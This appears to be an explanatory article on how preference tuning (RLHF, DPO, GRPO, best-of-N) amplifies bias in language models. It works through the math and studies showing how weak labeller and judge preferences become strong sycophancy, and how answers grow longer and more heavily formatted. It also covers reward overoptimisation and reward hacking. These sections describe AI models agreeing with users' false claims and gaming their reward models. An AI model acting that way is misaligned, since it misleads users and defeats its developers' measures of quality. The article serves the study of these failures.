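# How preference tuning amplifies bias, sycophancy and judge blind spots

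## What is preference tuning, and where can bias enter?

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer shows pairs of the model's answers to a judge, records which answer in each pair the judge prefers, and trains the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, more than 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers written by experts or sometimes by a stronger model. The best-known form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

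Some tasks can be graded without a judge, because a program can compare a sum with the known result or run code against a set of tests. But no simple program can check whether an email to a professor about a late assignment strikes the right tone, or whether a summary kept the part that mattered. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argues that nobody can write human preferences down as a loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, so training has to use comparisons between answers instead. Picking the better of two answers is also much easier than writing a good one. But a model trained on comparisons can pick up any pattern in them, including patterns unrelated to quality.

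### One prompt through the pipeline

Preference tuning starts with a model called the base policy. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a model viewed as a probability distribution over answers. For example, a developer might draw two answers from the base policy to the prompt "How many days does February have in a leap year?" One answer is "29." The other restates the question, mentions that February is the second month, and gives the number 29 twice. Both are correct, but the second is needlessly long. A labeller picks one, and the two answers and the label form a preference pair.

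A preference label carries very little information. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the one it was compared with. The label also usually omits how strong the preference was. For example, Anthropic's early labellers rated their preferences on an eight-point scale, but the company reduced each rating to a win or loss for training.

Developers therefore collect many pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors and gathered rankings on some 33,000 prompts. A contractor ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The method worked well enough that others in the field followed it. Labellers preferred the answers of a tuned model with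 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The pairs then train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. OpenAI made its own by taking the fine-tuned language model and replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number. To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model: the log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference of their scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each answer. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. The loss for a single pair is

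$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where x is the prompt, y_w the winner, y_l the loser and r the score. If the winner already sits two points above the loser, the loss is 0.13; if it sits two points below, 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model to shrink the average loss over all the pairs. Only differences enter the formula, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes nothing. The score has no absolute zero and ranks answers only against each other.

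The labels are also noisy. OpenAI's training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models in the same project predicted 72% of the choices made by the labellers whose data they were trained on, and 70% of those made by other labellers. When labellers disagree this often, a reward model can improve its predictions by using any feature that correlates even weakly with their choices, and response length may be one.

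The last step tunes the policy against the score. Chasing the score without limit would be a mistake, because the reward model learned from answers of the sort the base policy writes, and its scores for anything stranger are unreliable. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

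The first term is the average score of the answers that the policy π gives. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under π to its probability under the base policy, averaged over the answers π gives. It is zero when the two policies are the same. β is the optimisation pressure. A larger β weakens the penalty for moving away from the base policy, so training favours high scores more strongly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) writes β this way. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), like many other papers, multiplies the penalty by β, so its β is the inverse of the one used here. That paper also gives a second reason for the penalty, which is that without it the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

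In the ideal case, the objective has an exact solution. An answer's new probability is its old probability times e^{βr}, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

### Four ways to use the signal

OpenAI tuned InstructGPT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a value model predicts the score. PPO makes the answer's tokens more probable if the score is higher than predicted, and less probable if it is lower. The value model is a separate network of roughly the policy's size and is trained alongside it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the method's distinctive feature, a clipped objective. Once an update has changed a probability by more than a set fraction, moving it further in the same direction doesn't increase the objective. For language models, developers usually subtract the KL penalty from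 the reward at each token.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), proposed in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the value model. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, 64 in the paper's experiments. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. This division can amplify a small bias, because the best of four answers gets the same advantage whether the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 5 or 1, 1, 1 and 1.04. So if a group's answers are equally good and the reward model separates them only by a little extra credit for length, the longest is reinforced as strongly as an excellent answer among poor ones.

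Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, has no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by rearranging the exact solution above to solve for the reward. If tuning multiplies each answer's probability by e^{βr}, then the reward r equals 1/β times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only differences between rewards, so the constant drops out, and a developer can train the policy directly on the preference pairs. Each step raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, with most weight on the pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO still has an implicit reward, which can be as biased as any other. In the original tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large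 Language Model Post-Training* (2025) cites later studies in which carefully tuned PPO did better than DPO.

In best-of-N, the developer draws N answers from an unchanged policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. Like β, N controls how strongly the scores influence the output. At N = 1 they have no effect, and as N grows the chosen answer tends to score higher. Best-of-N needs no training run, so it is a convenient way to study optimisation pressure, and Shapira and colleagues use it for that. However, it can only return an answer that the policy produces within N tries.

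### Who does the judging

OpenAI's contractors passed a screening test, worked from written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a chat room. Most of the prompts came from customers, so the contractors had to guess what the customers meant. During training, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluation it told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Even careful labellers will carry such a mismatch between the instructions and the company's goals into their labels.

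Paid labelling is expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with deliveries over six weeks, as small. Users give feedback for free when a chatbot shows two answers side by side and asks which is better, or when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. Some companies train on these votes, and others use them only to compare models.

A judge model is a general language model prompted to grade or compare answers. It is far cheaper than paid annotators and can apply written principles, as in Constitutional AI. It also has biases, including one toward its own writing. According to a chapter summary from Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, developers tend to send hard or sensitive cases to people and use models to label in large volumes. Lambert writes that the balance between human and model labeling in the newest systems is unknown.

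Developers can constrain a judge model further with a rubric, a list of written criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt from a reference answer. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. In one version, a judge model checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. For example, if a rubric had just one essential, one important and one optional criterion, an answer that met only the essential one would score 1.0 out of 2.0, or 0.5.

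One motive for using rubrics was that reward models trained on preferences tend to overfit length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations graded against physicians' criteria, the best rubric variant beat a judge without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms. But in that variant the judge read the whole list of criteria and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10, so the judge still decided much of how to weigh them.

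Rubric-like criteria have since reached production models. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds them in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, often with only partial documentation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping the conventional reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the policy grades its own responses, using rubric-based data, and training improves its grading and writing together with only a small set of human annotations. The company calls the resulting scores highly robust. However, because the same network writes and grades, it may produce flaws that it cannot recognise and therefore does not penalise.

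### Labels, reward, policy

Bias towards padded answers can be present in the labels, the learned reward or the tuned policy, and finding it in one does not show that it is in the next. The labels are biased if labellers choose padded answers more often than their quality warrants. The learned reward is biased if padded answers score higher on average than short ones without being better, and the difference between the two averages is the reward tilt. The policy is biased if it pads when it should not. Amplification means that optimising against the preference signal made padding more common.

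In the February example, suppose the base policy has ten equally common ways of padding the answer. Labellers prefer nine of them to the plain "29" in 60% of comparisons. The tenth rambles until it contradicts itself, and labellers reject it 99 times in 100. Padded answers win 54% of all comparisons, so the labels favour padding overall. A reward model that fits these odds exactly scores each of the nine 0.41 points above the short answer and the tenth 4.6 points below it. The average padded answer therefore scores about 0.09 points *less* than the short one. Shapira and colleagues prove the general result that a few large losses can outweigh many small wins, so labellers can systematically prefer a behaviour without raising its average reward. This gives little protection, because the averages decide the outcome only under light optimisation pressure. Under stronger pressure, the nine popular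 versions prevail.

Suppose the reward is one point higher for every padded answer than for an unpadded one, but the base policy pads only one answer in ten thousand. At β = 1, tuning multiplies the odds of a padded answer by e, about 2.7, so the tuned policy pads fewer than three answers in ten thousand, a change hardly any user would notice. If the base policy padded half its answers, the same bias would raise the rate to 73%. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, the shift scales with p(1 − p), where p is the base policy's rate, so it is close to zero when the base policy almost never or almost always pads.

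Inferring biased labels from a biased policy is also unreliable. A tuned model that pads its answers may have learned to do so from the examples in supervised fine-tuning, before anyone compared answers. The computing set-up can also affect length. *DeepSeek-V4* warns that restarting interrupted answers from scratch during training favours short ones, because they are more likely to finish before the next interruption. The model then drifts towards brevity although no judge asked for it. Tracing padding to the labels requires measuring it in the base policy as well as the tuned one, then checking the scores and pairs in between.

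## Why does optimisation make a small bias larger?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that the answer is probably yes. Muscle cannot turn into fat, so a good reply corrects the user. This question comes from Shapira and colleagues, who study sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user who needs correcting. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the base policy agrees with the false claim in 30% of its answers, and that labellers choose an agreeing answer over a correction 62% of the time.

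Under the Bradley-Terry model, a mild 62% preference for agreeing answers corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. Suppose for now that every agreeing answer scores exactly 0.5 above every correction. Tuning multiplies each answer's probability by e^{βr}, where r is its score, and rescales, so it multiplies the odds of agreement by e^{0.5β}. Those odds start at 30 to 70. At β = 1 the multiplier is 1.6, and the tuned policy agrees 41% of the time. At β = 4 the multiplier is 7.4 and the rate is 76%. At β = 8 the multiplier is 55 and the rate is 96%. The labels are the same in all three cases. At β = 8 the policy writes corrections only 4% of the time, although labellers would still pick them in 38% of comparisons.

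Tuning adds β times the score gap to the log-odds of agreement. At β = 1 it adds the labellers' preference once, so a base policy that agreed half the time would end up agreeing 62% of the time, as often as labellers choose agreement. At β = 8 it adds the same preference eight times. The training objective doesn't require the policy to match the proportions in the labels. If agreeing answers score even slightly higher, agreeing more often raises the policy's average score, and only the KL penalty limits the increase.

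### The covariance condition

Real scores vary within each group, because some agreeing answers are fluent and others clumsy. Shapira and colleagues derive a formula that covers any pattern of scores. Let A(y) equal 1 if answer y agrees with the false claim and 0 if it corrects the claim. The tuned policy is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big]$$

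where Z is the rescaling factor. The tuned policy's rate of agreement is the average of A under these new probabilities, which equals the base policy's average of A·e^{βr} divided by Z. Subtracting the base policy's own rate gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(A,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. Since Z is always positive, agreement becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive, meaning that among the base policy's answers, those that agree have a larger e^{βr} on average than those that correct. The same derivation works if A stands for something else, such as the number of words in an answer or the presence of a bulleted list.

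For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the formula becomes

$$\text{change in rate} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where p is the base rate, m₁ is the average of e^{βr} among answers with the feature and m₀ is the same average among answers without it. In the muscle example, set the score of a correction to zero. At β = 1, m₀ is 1, m₁ is 1.65 and Z is 1.19. The change is 0.21 × 0.65 / 1.19, or about 11 percentage points, which takes 30% to 41%.

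The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half of the base policy's answers have the feature. But Z also depends on p, so under strong pressure the largest increases occur for rarer features. With a half-point gap and β = 8, the largest increase is from 12% to 88%, and a feature that appears in 1% of the base policy's answers grows to 36%. Being rare therefore keeps a feature from growing much only when the pressure is moderate. A base rate of exactly zero would stay at zero, because the formula can only reweight answers that the base policy already gives.

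Some forms of sycophancy are more common than others before preference tuning. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 openly available models from five families at different stages of training. When a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" came before a multiple-choice question, every pre-trained model deferred to the claim to some degree, and more when a professor made it than when an unreliable source did. When the user instead objected after the model had answered, without offering a reason or an alternative, pre-trained models largely kept their answers. All the later checkpoints changed their answers more often, including those that had been through supervised fine-tuning but no preference tuning. So some of this second form of sycophancy develops before preference tuning, which, by the covariance formula,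 would then have more of it to amplify.

### Weak pressure, strong pressure

When β is small, e^{βr} is close to 1 + βr, so the change in the rate is roughly β × p(1 − p) × the reward tilt. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the tilt is positive, meaning that agreeing answers score higher on average, weak enough pressure always increases agreement. In the muscle example, the approximation gives a rise of 0.21 × 0.5, or 10.5 percentage points, for each unit of β. At β = 1 it predicts 40.5%, close to the true 41.4%, but it fails at β = 8, where it predicts an impossible 114%.

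The exponential tilt is convenient because a few dozen scored answers are enough to estimate an average. Under stronger optimisation, the average is no longer a reliable guide, because the exponential weights the highest scores so heavily that a few top-scoring answers can determine the direction of the change.

Suppose that one correction in a hundred explains the misconception so clearly and kindly that it scores 2 points, while the other corrections still score 0 and every agreeing answer 0.5. Agreeing answers still score 0.48 points more on average. Agreement rises to 40% at β = 1 and 43% at β = 2, but falls to 28% at β = 3, below where it started, and to 9% at β = 4. By then the policy gives the outstanding correction most of the time. Shapira and colleagues' general version of this example shows that the trend can reverse whenever the rare answers score higher than anything in the other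 group. A few very high-scoring sycophantic answers can likewise come to dominate a policy's output even if the average correction scores better.

In real training, the high score might also be an error, because reward models are least reliable on unusual answers, and strong optimisation makes the scores of those answers matter most.

### Drawing several answers and keeping the best

Best-of-N follows a similar rule, but depends only on the order of the scores. Let U(y) be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than y. If there are no ties, y beats N − 1 other random answers with probability U(y)^{N−1}, and the change in the rate of agreement is

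$$N \cdot \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(A,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, best-of-N returns a correction only when all N answers are corrections, which has probability 0.7^N. Best-of-4 therefore agrees with the false claim 76% of the time, and best-of-16 more than 99% of the time. These rates are the same whether agreeing answers lead by 0.01 points or 0.5, so a tiny bias can have a very large effect if nothing else separates the answers.

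Scores usually vary for other reasons too. Suppose that agreeing answers still lead by 0.5 on average, but that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. Many corrections now score higher than many agreeing answers. Best-of-4 picks an agreeing answer about 41% of the time, and best-of-16 about 50%. How much best-of-N amplifies a bias therefore depends on how large the bias is compared with the ordinary spread of scores.

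Best-of-N also often misses rare answers. The outstanding correction above makes up 0.7% of the base policy's output, so a batch of 16 answers contains one only about 11% of the time. Even at N = 100, the chance is only about half. A developer who tested the reward model with best-of-16 would see agreement rise to 89%, although exact optimisation at β = 4 would reduce it to 9%.

### From labels to scores

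So far the score gap has been an assumption. To trace it back to the labels, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, which consist of one agreeing answer and one correction. They define a mixed-pair statistic:

$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

Here y₁ is an agreeing answer and y₀ is a correction, both drawn from the base policy, and P(y₁ ≻ y₀) is the probability that labellers prefer the agreeing one. B is the average log-odds in favour of agreement. If labellers split 62 to 38 in favour of agreement on every mixed pair, B is 0.49, which the example rounded to half a point. When the Bradley-Terry model describes the labellers correctly and the reward model fits their preferences perfectly, B equals the reward tilt.

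B averages log-odds, while a simple count of labels averages probabilities, so the padded answers in the February example could win most comparisons and still score lower on average. The same can happen with agreement. Suppose four in five agreeing answers are polite and beat a correction 77.5% of the time, while the rest flatter the user so crudely that they win only 0.1% of the time. Labellers then choose agreement in 62% of mixed pairs, but B is −0.39.

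In this case, very weak optimisation pressure lowers agreement slightly, from 30% to 29.8%. At β = 1, agreement rises to 54%, compared with 41% in the simpler version, because tuning removes crude flattery but makes polite flattery more common.

Labellers' preferences may also not fit any set of scores. They might prefer one answer to a second and the second to a third, but by margins that do not add up as the Bradley-Terry model requires. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is 0.32 in favour of agreement, yet the best-fitting reward model scores agreeing answers 0.07 points lower on average.

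They also prove a limit on how far a poor fit can lower the tilt. If the true and fitted probabilities for mixed pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted ones are off by ε on average, then the tilt is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.1, an average error of 3 percentage points subtracts 0.33, which lowers the muscle example's 0.49 to 0.16. An error of 5 points subtracts 0.56, so the bound no longer guarantees a positive tilt.

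### Does the tilt predict what happens?

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on SycophancyEval, a public collection of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. They generated 128 answers to each prompt, 64 with a system prompt (a hidden instruction to the model) to support the user's view and 64 with one to put accuracy first and correct the user. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored all the answers.

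Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and this is where the problem lies. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher for challenges such as "Are you sure?" than for tentative suggestions. On most prompts, corrections scored higher on average, and the theory predicts that weak optimisation should make the policy more truthful there.

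The researchers then tested whether tilt predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and ran best-of-N on an 8-billion-parameter model that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with positive tilt and less often on prompts with negative tilt.

Part of this result follows almost automatically, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. If it scores agreement higher, selecting the answers it scores highest should produce more agreement. The result is still informative because the tilt was measured on answers from other models that had been instructed to agree or disagree, yet it predicted the direction for answers that a new model wrote without such instructions. The tilt depends on which answers are in the sample, so this prediction could have failed.

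However, the two system prompts may have changed more than how much the answers agreed with the user. An answer written to support the user is likely to sound warmer and more confident, and the experiment did not control for length or emotional tone. Some of the measured tilt could therefore be a preference for an encouraging style. Also, not every user prompt contains a clear error. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, where agreeing does no harm.

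There is less evidence from actual training. In the one pair of models compared, the 8-billion-parameter model was more sycophantic after PPO tuning than before. Because the tilt was positive on only a minority of prompts, sycophancy could rise overall only if it shifted more on those prompts than on the others, or if the tilt measurements missed another cause.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, ran a controlled training experiment at Meta. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge model favour sycophantic answers. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against rubrics that emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, the emphasised rubrics had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than the suppressed ones. With randomly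 chosen values, the effect went in both directions. The experiment supports the idea that a judge's bias can pass into the policy. But the effect is far smaller than the jump from 30% to 76% in the muscle example, even though the 20 values were selected for their likely effect on sycophancy.

The effects may be smaller in practice, partly because the theory describes an ideal case. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited preference data, a reward model flexible enough to represent any scores, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum of the objective. Real reward models learn from limited data and generalise imperfectly from one prompt to another. Training also stops before the optimum, and a neural network cannot adjust the probability of each answer separately. The theory therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

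### How this differs from reward overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI had already measured a related problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which a policy gets worse because it has been pushed too far towards high scores. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

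The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy, and b shrinks as the proxy gets larger. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and it did not improve the gold score the policy reached at a given distance from its starting point.

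Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall alone. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both follow bell curves, and the gold score's variance is three times the noise's. On average, three quarters of any gain in the proxy score will then be a gain in the gold score. The policy improves more slowly than its proxy score does, but it never gets worse. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after extra words have stopped helping.

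The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two similar methods to train models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. As the models moved further from their starting point, their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. When the KL constraint was loose, performance often peaked after a quarter of the training data and then declined. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately.

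The pattern also appears with rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions reached its best gold score, 31.2%, around step 240. Its gold score then fell while its proxy score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the largest possible improvement grows roughly as

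$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once data is the limit, doubling the improvement takes roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons. The measured peaks followed the predicted curve closely, both for best-of-N and for the e^{βr} reweighting used in the muscle example. The pattern held even when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

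It is hard to tell in advance which reward models will remain reliable under optimisation. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs and how good the resulting policy was. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judge models that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges did better on fixed test sets, but the judges that answered immediately produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons.

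Overoptimisation and bias amplification both come from optimising hard for an imperfect score, but the flaw is in a different place in each case. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold model defines true quality, and the damage comes from the proxy's failure to copy it. If the gold model gave agreement half a point too much, the extra agreement would count as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up does not capture any mismatch between the labels and what people really want.

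In the theory of Shapira and colleagues, by contrast, agreement can increase even when the reward model reproduces the labellers' preferences perfectly. The increase can begin with the first small step of optimisation, long before the gold score would peak. Stopping early limits the increase, but the policy may not become less sycophantic even at the start.

Collecting more labels of the same kind reduces overoptimisation because the reward model learns to match the labellers' preferences more closely, but it does not correct a bias that the labellers actually have. It may even make amplification worse if developers follow Aouad and colleagues' recommendation to allow a larger KL divergence as the data grows, because a policy that is allowed to change more can follow the bias further.

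## Why do tuned models write longer and more heavily formatted answers?

Length is the easiest bias to measure, because a program can count the words in an answer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model answered in one sentence that adults have the muscle memory to keep still. After PPO tuning, it gave a seven-sentence answer that covered safety, medical conditions and medication before concluding that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

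### How much of the reward comes from length?

Singhal and colleagues tuned this model on three sets of preference pairs. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the winner. RLCD has no human labels. A language model writes a good answer and a deliberately unhelpful one, and the good one counts as the winner.

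| Data | Pairs won by the longer answer | Average tokens before PPO | Average tokens after PPO | Share of reward gain at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 | 94 | 27% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 | 257 | 53% |

The last column separates two ways the average score can rise. Answers may get better at every length, or the policy may shift towards lengths the reward model already favoured. The researchers sorted answers into 20-token bands and compared scores before and after tuning within each band. If tuning only replaced 100-token answers with 200-token ones of a kind the model could already write, the overall average would rise but no band would improve. On WebGPT, the average rose with almost no improvement within the bands.

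The 2% figure is uncertain because the WebGPT answers were so much longer after PPO that few length bands contained answers from both models. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack. The Stack figures are hard to compare with the others because those answers started near the maximum length allowed and had little room to grow.

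The researchers then replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone. An answer got the top score if it hit a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT, and a lower score the further it was from the target. Simulated annotators built from OpenAI models preferred the resulting answers to the untuned model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. The length-only reward
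scored 64% on RLCD and 59% on Stack, compared with 63% and 58% for ordinary PPO. Rewarding length alone therefore worked about as well as using a learned reward model, though the simulated annotators may themselves favour length.

The reward model favoured longer answers much more strongly than the labels did. Across eight answers to the same WebGPT question, length and score had an average correlation of 0.72, although always picking the longer answer would match only 55.7% of the labels. Singhal and colleagues examined the training process to find the cause. On most pairs, the scores of the two answers stayed close through several passes over the data, so the reward model had learned little from them. When it did become confident about a pair, it usually favoured the longer answer, even if the labeller had chosen the shorter one. A reward model can learn to favour length when the real reasons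 for a choice are too hard to learn.

### From a slight lean to a doubling

Answers also get longer under DPO. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two human-labelled datasets. In Anthropic's dialogues, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. For summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The tuned models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and weakening the KL penalty made them longer still. On the dialogues, most of the growth came in the first tenth of the first pass through the data, and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked there too. After that, only length and distance from the base policy kept rising.

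Unlike agreement with the user, which cannot exceed 100% of answers, length can keep increasing up to the token limit. A policy can therefore write answers longer than any that were compared in the preference data. Park and colleagues found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the training answers, but that length accounted for 30 to 46% of the variance in reward on the policy's own answers. They conclude that the bias comes from extrapolating beyond the data, much as in the overoptimisation experiments of Gao and colleagues.

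Part of that correlation probably comes from how the implicit reward is calculated, though. An answer's implicit reward is a sum of log ratios over its tokens. Those ratios are positive on average in text that the policy wrote, so a longer answer tends to have a higher reward regardless of what the labellers preferred. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO's objective is sensitive to length, and the paper's adjusted objective shortened answers by 10 to 40% while improving performance.

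The original form of GRPO has its own length bias. It averages the loss over each answer's tokens, so a longer wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites an analysis in which GRPO's objective lengthened outputs, especially incorrect ones. Growth in length alone is therefore weak evidence of biased labels.

Better evidence comes from comparing several reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same Reddit comparisons, each starting from a different pre-training run. They then used PPO to tune policies against each reward model and against the average of all five. Preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, but the policy tuned against the average ended up writing summaries twice as long as before and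 copying about twice as much text from the original post. The policies tuned against individual reward models also became wordier, so an accident in training one reward model cannot explain the result.

Tuning made lists more common even though the labels showed no overall preference for them. In Anthropic's dialogue data, about 8% of preferred answers and about 8% of rejected ones looked like lists. After tuning, roughly half of the answers did, both with the averaged reward and with three of the five individual reward models. The labels may still have favored lists on some kinds of prompt and other formats on others. The reward models may also have given lists credit for something that often comes with them, such as covering several points.

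These experiments used small models that are now old, but the problem persists. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard GRPO roughly doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A length-aware version raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers of 1,178 tokens, so a large improvement didn't require the extra length. Not every reward model favours long answers today. Four of the five in *One Bias After Another* (2026) were less accurate on maths problems when the correct solution was the wordy one.

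### Lists, bold text, links and emojis

Both people and AI judges tend to choose formatted answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared winning and losing answers in several large collections. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models, 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers contained bold text. In a collection judged by GPT-4, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%, a much wider gap. Lists appeared in 38.8% of winners and 31.7% of losers in the Chatbot Arena votes, and in 61.7% and 50.0% in the GPT-4 collection, which is nearly the same ratio.

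Zhang and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4 favors answers with emojis and links and that people do not. The human votes lean slightly the same way as GPT-4's. Emojis appeared in 0.73% of winning answers and 0.62% of losing answers, and links in 1.20% and 1.08%.

Winning answers may contain more bold text only because stronger models use more of it. To rule this out, the researchers took answers with one kind of formatting and removed it, making 200 counterfactual pairs for each kind. A judge indifferent to formatting would pick each version half the time. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model favoured the formatted version, with ties counted as half.

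| Model | Bold | List | Link | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (judge model) | 89.5 | 75.75 | 87.25 | 86.75 |
| Skywork-Critic (judge model) | 99.25 | 88.75 | 75 | 97.25 |
| Pairwise-model (compares two answers) | 97 | 93.5 | 84.75 | 70.5 |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 64.5 | 15 |
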